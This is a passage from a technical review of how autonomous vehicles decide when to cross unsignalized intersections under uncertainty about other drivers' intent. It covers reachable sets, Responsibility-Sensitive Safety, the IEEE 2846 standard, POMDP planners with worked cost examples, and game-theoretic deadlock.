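The models also capture little of how cars influence each other. Lefèvre's captures the most, because each driver's expected behavior depends on all the other cars, but it projects those cars at constant speed. A stopped car with priority would never arrive, so the waiting driver would be expected to go, which is the mistake Talos made when Odin stopped. The 2012 version mixed in a typical speed profile, which should reduce the problem. Neither version covers two drivers who each wait to see what the other does.

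Armand, Filliat and Ibañez-Guzman (2016), in *A Bayesian Framework for Preventive Assistance at Road Intersections*, extended the Bayesian approach from detecting danger to choosing how to help a driver approaching a stop sign, including before the situation becomes dangerous. They tested it on data recorded under controlled conditions. More recent systems often use neural networks to learn the probabilities from recorded traffic, or build the probabilities into the planner that decides when to go.

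Late braking would remain a problem even with perfect probabilities. A car that is 16 metres from the line at 10 metres per second, or 1.6 seconds away, can still stop by braking at 3.1 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. Until it brakes, its track may look just like that of a car whose driver does not intend to stop. One second before the line, stopping would take 5 m/s², and most drivers who mean to stop have started to brake, so the estimate would be much more reliable. But an autonomous car travelling at 50 km/h and due at the conflict point at the same moment has to start braking about 1.4 seconds before reaching it, while the other driver's intent is still in doubt.

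## From 2010: planning for every move another driver could make

An estimate of intent can stay wrong until it is too late to brake, so some researchers tried to do without one. In their approach, the autonomous car computes every move the other car could make within assumed limits, and it goes only if none would lead to a collision.

### Reachable sets

A car's reachable set contains every position it could have at a given moment if its driver stays within certain limits on acceleration, braking and steering. Suppose a car is 20 metres from the conflict point and travelling at 8 metres per second (29 km/h), and its driver will accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² and brake at no more than 1.5 m/s². After *t* seconds, the car has covered between 8*t* − 0.75*t*² and 8*t* + *t*² metres, which is 7.25 to 9 metres after one second and 13 to 20 metres after two.

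Setting each expression equal to 20 gives an earliest arrival of two seconds and a latest arrival of four. The autonomous car is safe if it clears the conflict point in less than two seconds, or if it stays out until the other car has gone through. The result depends heavily on the limits.

| Strongest acceleration (m/s²) | Strongest braking (m/s²) | Earliest arrival (s) | Latest arrival (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
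| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | Never |

This car can stop within 20 metres by braking gently, at 1.6 m/s². Under any realistic limit on braking, its arrival time therefore has no upper bound.

New measurements narrow the reachable set without any guess about the driver's intent. If the driver brakes at 1.5 m/s² for one second, the car's earliest possible arrival changes from 2.0 to 2.6 seconds after the start. The reachable set also handles a stopped car, which Talos's time-to-contact check did not, because the set includes the positions the car could reach by pulling away.

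When the other car can steer as well as change speed, computing its full set of possible paths takes a lot of computing power. *Threat Assessment Design for Driver Assistance System at Intersections* (Aoude, Luders and colleagues, 2010) approximated the set with a tree of random paths. The software rated each escape manoeuvre by how soon it could end in a collision, and it sampled more paths for the intent that a classifier ranked most likely. The tree can miss a dangerous path, so the method can't guarantee that a manoeuvre is safe.

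### The capture set

Verma and Del Vecchio (2011), in *Safety in Semi-autonomous Multi-vehicle Systems*, worked out how long an autonomous car can wait before it must act to avoid a collision. They defined a capture set, which contains all the combinations of positions and speeds from which no action by the autonomous car is certain to prevent a collision. Outside the set, the car's driving is unrestricted. When it is about to enter the set, it must accelerate or brake. More throttle always puts a car further along its path, so the software needs to check only full throttle and full braking.

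Suppose the other car could arrive at any time between 2 and 4 seconds from now. The autonomous car would arrive after 2.5 seconds at full throttle and after 3.5 seconds under full braking. Both times fall inside the window, so the cars are in the capture set. If the software could detect that the other driver was not braking, the window would shrink to between 2 and 2.5 seconds, and full braking would be safe.

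Verma and Del Vecchio used intent this way, without probabilities. Their software assumed that a driver was either accelerating or braking, and it ruled out one of the two when the car's average acceleration no longer fitted it. Using data from five volunteers, the software allowed for any acceleration from −0.60 to 0.77 m/s² while both were possible. Once it had ruled out braking, the range shrank to between −0.07 and 0.77 m/s².

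Eight other volunteers then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a model car, 37.5 centimetres long, on a track that overlapped with the autonomous car's. The researchers told them to speed up or brake at a set point so that both cars would be in the conflict area together. According to the Verma and Del Vecchio paper, the autonomous car intervened 97 times. The cars entered the capture set three of those times and collided once, so the car avoided a collision in 96 interventions. MIT News reported 97 avoided collisions in 100 trials, but 97 is the paper's total number of interventions. Verma and Del Vecchio attribute the failures mainly to communication delays, which left the software working with outdated positions.

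The test was hard in that the volunteers were trying to cause collisions, but it was easy in other respects. The method assumed that drivers never change their minds. The software also kept both cars above 0.35 metres per second, so the other car always arrived eventually and the autonomous car never had to deal with a driver who had stopped.

### The freezing robot problem

When another driver stops at an intersection, a car that plans for every possible move may never go. Suppose another car is waiting at a four-way stop, five metres from the conflict point. If both cars accelerate at 2 m/s², the other car can reach the conflict point in 2.2 seconds, while the autonomous car needs 3.9 seconds to clear the junction. The autonomous car can't prove that going is safe as long as the other car waits there, so if both cars use the same software, neither ever goes.

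Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described the freezing robot problem in robots moving through crowds. When the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause argue that this happens because the robot predicts people's movements as if they would not make room for it, and that uncertainty about where people will go has little to do with the problem. On their account, narrower predictions would not solve it.

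The same can happen at a junction. If cars on the main road pass every four seconds and the autonomous car needs a five-second gap, even a perfect forecast shows no usable gap. One opens only if a driver slows down to let the car in, and a planner that assumes other drivers won't react to the car's movements cannot predict that.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* later tested a planner that modelled cooperation. At close to one person per square metre, it did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Pedestrians can step aside within a second, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for cars.

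A planner can therefore freeze at an intersection because it considers too wide a range of moves by other drivers, or because it doesn't account for how they would cooperate. Most work on reachable sets has dealt with the first cause.

### Checking against lawful behaviour

The usual remedy is to plan only for what other drivers may lawfully do. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes software that computes all the space another car could occupy, then removes any part where the car would be breaking a traffic rule. In an example with a no-passing sign, the method also removed places that a car could have reached only by breaking the rule earlier, which left the autonomous car more room to plan a safe path. At a four-way stop, the same method would end the waiting car's predicted space at its stop line whenever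 it was the autonomous car's turn, so the autonomous car could go.

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) ran reachable-set checks in test drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Pek and a co-author, such checks were not yet ready for ordinary traffic because they were too slow for planners that choose a new path 20 or more times a second and could not rule out collisions beyond a limited time. Many also provided no alternative when a plan failed the check.

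In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aimed for what they call legal safety, meaning that the autonomous car never causes an accident as long as everyone else keeps to the traffic rules. Their software checks each path the ordinary planner proposes against all lawful movements of other road users and prepares a fallback, such as braking to a stop in a safe place. If the next proposal fails the check, the car carries out the fallback it already has.

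In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich, Althoff said the check prevented accidents in simulations of everyday traffic without making the car drive any worse. This is the developers' own account, and simulated road users may follow the rules more often than real ones.

The method is still in use. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to decisions made by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It forecasts each car's most likely movement to help with interactions such as keeping a proper distance, and the set of lawful movements to rule out collisions.

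### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli self-driving technology company, reached a similar position by way of liability law. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Their goal is instead that the autonomous car should never cause a crash and should make up for reasonable mistakes by others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into formulas, including "Right-of-way is given, not taken."

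Where two routes cross, RSS treats a pair of cars as safely apart if any one of these conditions holds:

1. The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other car's route.
2. One car is ahead of the other, and the car behind can stop in time even if the one in front brakes hard.
3. The periods in which the two cars could reach any shared point do not overlap.

In the first condition, RSS assumes that the car without priority accelerates for its driver's response time and then brakes at a modest rate. Suppose the car from the earlier example is now 20 metres from the edge of a main road, facing a stop sign, and that it accelerates at 2 m/s² during the response time and then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 14.4 metres to stop if the response time is half a second, which is safe, but 21.5 metres if the response time is one second, which is dangerous. In the dangerous case its driver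 must brake, while the car on the main road may continue normally.

Under RSS, priority does not entitle a car to drive into one that is already in the way. If a car is stuck in the junction, an approaching car that has enough distance to stop must do so, even with a green light. The same rule lets a car without priority pull out as long as the car on the main road can stop in time, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider crucial in dense traffic. RSS therefore addresses part of the freezing problem by relying on other drivers to brake.

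This can lead to bold driving. With the one-second response time and the same rates, a car travelling on the main road at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) needs 47 metres to stop. At that speed it covers 47 metres in 3.4 seconds, and few of the drivers filmed in the San Francisco Bay Area would have turned across a gap that short.

Under RSS, an autonomous car that cannot tell which way another car is going must satisfy the rules for every route the other car could take. It therefore does not need to infer route intent, but it ends up waiting for cars that turn off before reaching it.

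Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no crashes would happen if everyone followed their rules. The proof assumes limits on what other drivers do, such as how hard the car in front can brake. If that limit were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow. If it were set too low, real drivers would exceed it more often, and the proof would not apply. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

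*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) argues that RSS does not define right of way or specify when it passes from one car to another. Where no clear rule applies, most people yield to whoever can occupy the space faster and more easily. RSS takes the priority of each route as given, so it offers little help at a four-way stop where two drivers each believe they arrived first.

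RSS only partly avoids predicting human behaviour, although Mobileye still presents it as a way to avoid this task, which it considers unmanageable. The limits are assumptions about how people drive. RSS also requires the car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another. To plan that manoeuvre, the car assumes the other vehicle will carry on as it is, which is a simple prediction.

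### IEEE 2846

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for reasonable limits on what to assume about other road users (IEEE, 2022). For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider in their safety models. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE warns that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

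A companion guide, IEEE 3321, followed in April 2025 and explains how to find values for the assumptions and update them as a situation develops. Developers still have considerable freedom to choose the values, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had not wanted. In May 2026 the working group reported that it had published an amendment with more scenarios and kinds of road user (IEEE, 2026). The group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, but not Mobileye, which plans to run its own robotaxis, as IAA Mobility reported in June 2026.

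### Drivers who break the rules

Planning only for lawful behaviour can fail because drivers often do not yield. Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign at 8 metres per second, and the software assumes that its driver could brake at up to 8 m/s² in an emergency. The car can stop within four metres, so its driver might still obey the sign until the car is four metres from the line. By then, the car is 0.9 seconds from a conflict point three metres beyond the line. An autonomous car that would reach that point at the same moment at 50 km/h has to start braking about 1.4 seconds beforehand, so the software would detect the violation too late.

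The software could instead assume that drivers brake at no more than 3 m/s². It would then stop relying on the other driver 10.7 metres before the line, 1.7 seconds from the conflict point, which is early enough. But the autonomous car would also brake for every driver who stops late and hard.

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) defends planning only for lawful behaviour on the grounds that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a crash is neither meaningful nor possible. That is a good argument against planning for everything, but it does not show that traffic rules should determine which moves to plan for. Unless a planner weighs each move by its probability, it treats all the moves in its set as equally important and ignores the rest. It therefore either gives running a stop sign the same importance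 as stopping or ignores it.

Costa, Cerrito and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields*. Their planner tracks only cars that have priority over the autonomous car and cars without priority whose paths would cross its own if they failed to stop. For each tracked car, it forecasts how close the car will be to the middle of the junction and converts this into a number between 0 and 1. The largest of these numbers sets the strength of a penalty for entering the junction, so the autonomous car slows down when the junction is likely to be occupied and speeds up as it clears.

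In one of two simulated scenarios, the autonomous car had to give way to three cars from the right and had priority over two others. It slowed down for all five. It sped up and crossed about 15 seconds after reaching the junction, when the three had passed and the other two had almost stopped. The planner therefore waits for evidence that drivers without priority are yielding, which takes longer but gives protection that planning only for lawful moves does not.

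The scenario did not include a driver who failed to stop, so the protection remains untested. The planner also assumes that each car's exit is known, from its indicators or by radio, and that each car keeps its present speed. It stops monitoring a car without priority once that car is stationary, and it updates its plan only every five seconds. If a driver stopped and then pulled out, as Odin did in front of Talos in 2007, the autonomous car might enter the junction before its next plan accounted for the movement.

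## From 2012: deciding when to go while intent is uncertain

A planner that assigns probabilities to another driver's intentions can weigh that driver's possible moves by how likely they are, instead of treating all lawful moves alike. It can also estimate the value of better evidence, so the car can decide whether to go, wait or find out more first.

### The parts of the problem

Most planners of this kind use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Bouton and colleagues built one for a car stopped on a side road at a T-junction, waiting to turn onto the main road.

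| Part of the model | Meaning | At the T-junction |
|---|---|---|
| States | Everything that affects what happens next, including hidden intent | Each car's position, heading, speed and acceleration, and whether each driver is holding a steady speed or changing it |
| Actions | What the car can do at each step | Brake at 4 or 2 m/s², keep its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s² |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state | A motion formula for each kind of driver, with random variation and a chance that the driver switches |
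| Observations | What the sensors measure | Other cars' positions and speeds, with typical errors of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s |
| Rewards | Points for good and bad outcomes | +100 for crossing, −2,000 for a collision, about −5 for each quarter of a second |
| Belief | The probabilities of the hidden states | The car's estimate of which kind of driver each one is, renewed every quarter of a second |

The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every belief the car might reach. The best policy has the highest expected total reward:

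*V* = E[*R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …]

*R*₀, *R*₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and *γ* is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The belief changes by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier examples, so a policy can include a plan such as "creep forward, then go if the other car slows and wait if it doesn't".

### One decision, worked through

Suppose the car estimates a 0.9 probability that an approaching driver will yield. In this invented example, the penalties are 1,000 for a crash, 10 for waiting and 3 for creeping forward. Going has no penalty if the driver yields. Assume for now that creeping forward reveals for certain what the driver will do.

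| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Go now | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 |
| Wait | 10 |
| Creep, then go or wait | 3 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 |

A planner that acted only on the most likely intent would choose to go, the worst of the three plans, because it would assume the driver is yielding. Creeping is the best plan when the estimated probability of yielding is between 0.3 and 0.997. Below that range the driver will probably not yield, so the car may as well wait, and above it the remaining risk is too small to justify creeping.

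The value of knowing the driver's intent is how much that knowledge lowers the best average cost. At a belief of 0.9, it lowers the cost from 10 to 1, a saving of 9, so getting it at a cost of 3 makes sense. At 0.999, going costs 1 on average, and knowing the intent would save only 0.99.

Creeping rarely reveals a driver's intent for certain, though. Suppose that 90 per cent of yielding drivers slow down after the car creeps, and so do 10 per cent of drivers who won't yield, perhaps for a bump. If the approaching car slows, the probability that its driver won't yield falls from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The average cost of going would still be 12, more than the cost of waiting. The car would wait whether or not the other car slowed, so creeping first would only raise the total cost to 13. Creeping once lowers the average cost only if fewer than about 5 per cent of the drivers who won't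 yield slow down.

Creeping twice can still be slightly better than waiting. The average cost is 9.2 if the car creeps again whenever the other car slows, and goes only if the other car slows both times. A planner that looked only one step ahead would never find this plan. The 9.2 figure is optimistic because it treats the two observations as independent, and a driver slowing for a bump may slow both times. The calculation also leaves out that creeping is a signal to the other driver, who may respond to it.

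The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes an intersection method that uses a hidden Markov model to find each driver's most likely intention. The method only estimates intent and cannot choose actions to gain information, so it performs poorly when the car needs to reduce its uncertainty before acting.

An autonomous car must also decide when to go if its view is blocked. Researchers at MIT and Toyota designed a model that estimates the risk from obstructions, sensor errors, the speed of other cars and how attentive their drivers are. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, it may advise a car to stop, pull out, or edge forward to gather more data.

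### Policies computed before the drive

In 2012, Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues, in *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, modelled a near miss from the Urban Challenge, apparently the one between Caroline and Talos. Their model gives the other car one of four kinds of driver:

- A distracted driver usually stops before the intersection, but has a 10 per cent chance of not stopping.
- An oblivious driver speeds up to 2 metres per second and ignores everyone else.
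- An impatient driver speeds up when the autonomous car slows, slows when it speeds up, and never stops completely.
- An opportunistic driver does the same but will stop to avoid a collision.

The simplest version treats the positions and speeds of both cars as known, so the belief covers only the kind of driver. This saves a lot of computing. With four kinds of driver and 1,000 possible combinations of position and speed for the two cars, the belief takes three numbers instead of the 3,999 needed for a general belief over everything.

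Bandyopadhyay's group compared their planner with four others that each assumed one particular kind of driver, running 10,000 simulations for each result. Their planner did almost as well as the one that assumed the right kind, while those that assumed the wrong kind usually did poorly. Performance fell moderately when the sensors placed the other car in a neighbouring 2.5-metre cell 30 per cent of the time.

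The simulated drivers were the same four kinds as in the planner's model. The test therefore shows that the car can recognise the kind of driver soon enough to act on it, but not that real drivers fall into these four groups. The cars also moved at no more than 4 metres per second (14 km/h), and each driver's intent stayed fixed throughout the encounter.

The same researchers tested the risk of acting on a single guess about where a pedestrian was heading. One planner kept a belief about the pedestrian's destination but acted only on the most likely one, while the other weighed them all. The researchers tuned the second planner so that both took about the same time, then counted how often the vehicle came too close to a pedestrian over 4,500 runs for each condition. At a zebra crossing, the rate was 4.8 per cent for the first planner and zero for the second. On a street without a crossing,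 the rates were 2.5 and 0.3 per cent. When pedestrians on that street moved very erratically, the rates were closer, at 5.8 and 5.0 per cent, because there was less to learn from their movements.

One zebra-crossing run shows how the difference arises. After five seconds, the pedestrian had reached the point where the path over the crossing split from the path straight ahead, and the belief was divided almost evenly between the two. The first planner held its speed because the path straight ahead seemed slightly more likely. A second later the pedestrian was crossing, and neither braking nor accelerating could prevent an accident. The second planner accelerated at five seconds and got past before any danger arose.

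Sezer, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2015), in *Towards autonomous navigation of unsignalized intersections under uncertainty of human driver intent*, applied the method to merging at a T-junction. They modeled how drivers behave there and reported fewer accidents and shorter crossing times than with a time-to-merge rule. They also tested the planner on a real autonomous car among human-driven ones. Hubmann (2021), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving*, describes what appears to be this work as promising, but notes that it covers one real-world scenario. One scenario can show that the planner runs on a car, but it is far too little to measure an accident rate.

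Hubmann also points out that policies computed before the drive do not generalise well to complex scenes, where the number of cars and lanes varies.

### Searching while the car drives

Later planners compute an action only for the car's current belief, and repeat the calculation as it drives. Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, did this for a vehicle among pedestrians, despite concerns that the computation would take too long.

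The concern is reasonable. With the four actions of the T-junction planner and 15 steps of a quarter of a second, there are more than a billion sequences of actions, before counting what the sensors might observe along the way. Online planners sample a small part of these possibilities:

1. The software draws one possible situation from the belief. If the belief in yielding is 0.9, about nine draws in ten contain a driver who yields.
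2. It simulates that situation forward, choosing an action and generating an observation at each step.
3. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for every action it tried.
4. It repeats this until the time runs out, then carries out the first action with the best average.

In the second step, the software has to divide its effort between actions that look good and actions it has hardly tried. A common rule is to pick the action with the highest score:

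score = average reward + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of simulations so far, *n* is how many of them used this action, and *c* sets how much the search explores. Suppose that, after 100 simulations, waiting averages −10 over 90 tries and creeping averages −14 over ten. With *c* = 10, the scores are −7.7 and −7.2, so the software tries creeping next even though its average is lower.

These planners save computing time by considering only a few levels of acceleration, looking only a few seconds ahead and using a rough estimate for everything after that. They also group similar observations, or limit how many new ones they consider, because exact measurements almost never repeat.

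Sampling can miss rare dangers. If a driver has a 1 per cent chance of not yielding and the software draws 100 situations, there is a 37 per cent chance that the driver yields in all of them, and going then looks free of risk. With 300 draws, that chance falls to 5 per cent.

In *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024) took aerial recordings of a roundabout and a three-way junction, replaced one yielding car with a simulated autonomous car, and ran each setting 50 times. At the roundabout, crashes were common with 100 or fewer sampled situations, or 500 or fewer simulated futures. With 300 sampled situations and 3,000 simulated futures, most of the settings they tried led to no crashes.

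With those settings, a laptop needed six seconds of computing for about eight seconds of driving when the car planned in one-second steps. It needed ten seconds with half-second steps and 24 with quarter-second steps, both too slow for use on the road without faster hardware or software.

### What the online planners achieved

Bouton's group tested their planner in a traffic simulator, with 1,000 runs for each turn. They compared it with a rule of pulling out when the next car is more than 4.5 seconds away, a threshold they chose because it led to no collisions.

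| Turn | Method | Time to cross | Collisions | Successful crossings | Time other traffic spent braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | POMDP planner | 10.6 s | 0 | 100% | 0.37 s |
| Right | 4.5-second rule | 10.7 s | 0 | 100% | 0.12 s |
| Left | POMDP planner | 10.4 s | 0.2% | 99.0% | 0.38 s |
| Left | 4.5-second rule | 10.8 s | 0 | 100% | 0.19 s |

In this traffic, the planner saved less than half a second and made other drivers brake for longer. It was more useful in dense traffic, where it saved up to 6.1 seconds on right turns. Its 0.2 per cent collision rate represents two collisions in 1,000 runs, and a planner with that true rate would complete 1,000 runs without a collision about one time in seven. The test is therefore too small to show that the simple rule is safer, but one collision in 500 left turns would be unacceptable on a real road.

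Bouton and colleagues suggest that the collisions happened because their planner assumed that other cars hold either a steady speed or a steady acceleration, while the simulated drivers adjusted to the traffic around them. They introduced this mismatch on purpose, to test the planner with an imperfect model. After 2.5 seconds, the predicted positions were wrong by 2.15 metres on average, about half a car length.

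Hubmann, Schulz and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Driving in Uncertain Environments*, treated the other driver's route as the hidden quantity. In one simulated run, the autonomous car wants to turn left onto a main road. One car is coming from the right, and another is coming from the left that may either continue straight across the autonomous car's path or turn off without crossing it.

After nine seconds the second car's route is still unclear, so the autonomous car slows slightly to keep both options open while it collects more observations. After 12 seconds the estimated probability of a turn is high enough, and the autonomous car merges ahead of the car from the right. A planner that had to choose a single speed profile to suit both routes missed that gap. A planner told the route in advance also took the gap, and drove almost the same way as the POMDP planner.

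The results were similar at a larger junction with three other cars that had ten possible routes in total. Both comparisons use individual runs, so they show the benefit of postponing a decision but not how often the planner would crash.

### How the driver model and the prices shape the result

Hubmann's model assumes that a driver brakes at 1.5 m/s² if the autonomous car would reach the conflict point one to five seconds before them. This assumption made the planner approach the intersection faster. The model varies each driver's acceleration at random, but it has no hidden variable for whether a driver is willing to yield. The planner could assign a high probability to a driver's route and still be wrong about whether that driver would brake. Some drivers, like one group in the Swedish survey, rarely yield.

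A richer model would help only if its probabilities were right for the place, since gap acceptance varies so much between cities and junctions. Bey, Sackmann and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Handling Prediction Model Errors in Planning for Automated Driving Using POMDPs* by planning for errors in the assumed behaviour of other road users.

Designers also choose the penalty for a crash. The T-junction planner loses about 5 points for each quarter of a second, or 20 points a second, and 2,000 points for a collision. Ignoring any discount on later penalties, it would accept a 1 per cent risk of collision to cross one second sooner. Bouton's group chose the values to separate the outcomes by several orders of magnitude, rather than basing them on the harm that crashes cause. Hubmann sets a penalty of 10,000 for a collision and 100 per planning step for each metre per second below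 the desired speed. Driving 5 metres per second too slowly for 20 steps therefore carries the same penalty as a crash.

Engineers can make the car wait longer by raising the penalty for a crash. Bandyopadhyay's group count this control over the trade-off as an advantage. It makes explicit a value judgement that a fixed gap threshold hides, but the penalties chosen still need a justification, which these studies do not provide.

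Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Wei and colleagues note that testing usually starts there because simulation is cheaper, faster and safer. Recorded traffic is more realistic, but the recorded cars cannot react to the autonomous car. Kollarčík and Hanzálek consider this acceptable when the autonomous car has to yield.

At their three-way junction, the car with priority always turned off harmlessly, though the planner could not predict this. Some of the settings that had caused crashes at the roundabout scored higher here than the careful ones, because with them the planner ignored the danger and did not slow down. A set of test cases with few real conflicts could therefore lead engineers to choose a reckless planner.

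### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still usually tested planners at simulated intersections in 2025. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) tests three POMDP solvers and a rule-based planner at four-way junctions with up to three other cars and occasional pedestrians.

QMDP, one of the three solvers, is fast because it values each action as if all uncertainty would disappear after the next step. In the worked example, it would rate standing still as highly as creeping forward if both had a cost of 3, because it assumes that the driver's intent will be known afterwards in either case. It can choose an action that balances the possible intents, but it gives an action no extra value for helping to reveal the driver's intent.

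*Vec-QMDP* (2026) uses the same simplification to plan in real time, running many calculations in parallel on ordinary processors. The car chooses from nine manoeuvres, which combine three paths with sideways shifts of −1, 0 or +1 metre. Each manoeuvre lasts two seconds and the plan covers eight seconds, so there are 6,561 possible sequences of four manoeuvres. The belief comes from a neural network that predicts several possible paths for each road user.

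*When to Probe and When to Act* (November 2026) is about gathering information and when to stop gathering it. Its planner uses a single measure of how clear the belief is to set both how much the car gains by probing the other driver's intent and how cautious its safety limit is. As the belief becomes clearer, the car probes less. The reasoning for varying the safety limit is that a fixed margin can leave a car deadlocked even when its predictions improve, as long as some uncertainty remains.

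The safety limit uses the average of the worst outcomes instead of all outcomes. In the worked example, at a belief of 0.99, going has an average penalty of 10, the same as waiting. But the worst 5 per cent of outcomes from going have an average penalty of 200, so a planner that limits this figure would not treat the two plans as equal.

### Checking for diverging intent before the car commits

A POMDP planner accounts in advance for the dangers of a manoeuvre, but only those in its model. Once the car is under way, it may be too late to correct a mistake. In 2007, for example, Boss could not abort a crossing. In *Gating Before Commitment*, Xu and Sankar (2026) propose a separate check that can block a manoeuvre just before the car commits to it.

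Ten times a second, their software turns the camera's view into a short text with the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. A small language model then assigns probabilities to five labels for the other vehicle: yield, block, merge, pass and uncertain. A fixed table gives a number *d* between 0 and 1 for how badly the likeliest label fits the manoeuvre the car is about to make. If *c* is the probability of that label, the score is:

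*s* = (1 − *c*) + *d*

The software smooths the score over time, giving each new value a weight of 30 per cent. If the smoothed score reaches 0.35, the software blocks sideways corrections and steers the car back towards the centre of its lane. It ignores the threshold when the most likely label is "uncertain".

Xu and Sankar's main case happened on a rural road, not at an intersection. After an oncoming pickup had passed, a car under automated control made a sideways correction, left the road and rolled over. In the replay, the model's most likely label was "pass", with a probability of 0.51, and *d* was 0.8 because the car was about to cross its lane. The score was therefore 1.29, and a single reading of that size adds 0.39 to the smoothed score, enough to trigger the check. In all ten replays, the check acted 0.17 seconds before the car would have left its lane. Xu and Sankar did not have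 the car's real planner, so they used a stand-in.

They also tested the check on four short crash videos. It raised an alarm before the drift began in three of them, but no alarm came early enough to keep the car in its lane, because the car was already at the edge.

The first version raised nine false alarms in 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving, each because the software counted "uncertain" as half a conflict. Treating "uncertain" as no opinion reduced the number to two, or 0.34 a minute, which would still be about 20 an hour. On motorway recordings outside the conditions the software was calibrated for, the rate was 7.5 a minute.

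The language model is the weaker part of the proposal, particularly for intersections. It recognised only 5 per cent of the yielding vehicles in its validation data, though the data contained few of them. On recordings of other vehicles, a simple rule based on their movement detected 80 per cent of the conflicts, while the full score detected 23 per cent at the same false alarm rate. A check of this kind could use the simple rule instead.

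Xu and Sankar's change to the "uncertain" label would also have a drawback at a stop sign. If the check counts uncertainty as a conflict, the car may never pull out, and if the check ignores uncertainty, the car may pull out in front of a driver whose intent is unclear. A check that can only allow or block a manoeuvre cannot make the car creep forward for a better look, so the planner has to make that choice.

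## From 2015: cars that show their own intent and influence other drivers

A car's own movements influence what other drivers decide, but planners that infer intent usually assume those drivers have already decided. One of Google's early test cars ran into trouble because its engineers overlooked this influence.

Richtel and Dougherty (2015), in *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*, reported in the New York Times that Google's self-driving cars were often more cautious than the drivers around them. In one example, which ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?* retells, a car got stuck at a four-way stop during a 2009 test. Its software was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward. They probably thought the stationary car was giving way, so they went, which kept it waiting.

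By 2011 Google's cars inched forward too, moving up a little at a four-way stop if the others did not let them take their turn. In 2015 a spokeswoman said the company was still working on this behaviour and on looking for signs of an opening. Groden (2015), in *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you*, lists other changes, such as cutting corners and pausing less often. In July 2015 Chris Urmson, who had worked on Boss and now led Google's project, said the prototypes were "a little more cautious than they need to be".

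Groden also reports that human drivers rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of the cars' 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars drove too cautiously. It is hard to know how much the caution contributed without a figure for ordinary cars in the same traffic.

If the car's own movements affect whether another driver yields, the planner needs a separate probability of yielding for each movement it considers. For example, the same driver might yield to a stationary car two times in ten and to a creeping one seven times in ten.

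### Two stable outcomes

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe this. Suppose two cars reach a crossing together and each can go or wait. In the invented scores below, the first number in each cell is for the autonomous car and the second is for the other driver.

| | Other driver waits | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous car waits | −8, −8 | −5, 0 |
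| Autonomous car goes | 0, −5 | −100, −100 |

A car that waits while the other crosses loses 5 points. If both wait, each loses 8, because they lose time and still have to settle who goes first. If they crash, each loses 100.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. This table has two, one where the autonomous car goes and the other car waits, and one where the reverse happens. Both are reasonable, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them.

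A simpler kind of game has no such ambiguity. In a merging example from Lin and Tian, yielding gives a car 2 or 5 points depending on what the other car does, and accelerating gives it 1 or 3. Yielding is better either way, so the best choice does not depend on the other driver's intent. Lin and Tian note that such cases are rare in real traffic.

In the crossing game, the autonomous car's best choice depends on *p*, the probability that the other driver goes. Waiting scores −5*p* − 8(1 − *p*) on average, and going scores −100*p*, so the car should go only if *p* is below 8/103, or about 7.8 per cent. The same threshold applies to the other driver. If each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will go, both wait, and they can stay stuck.

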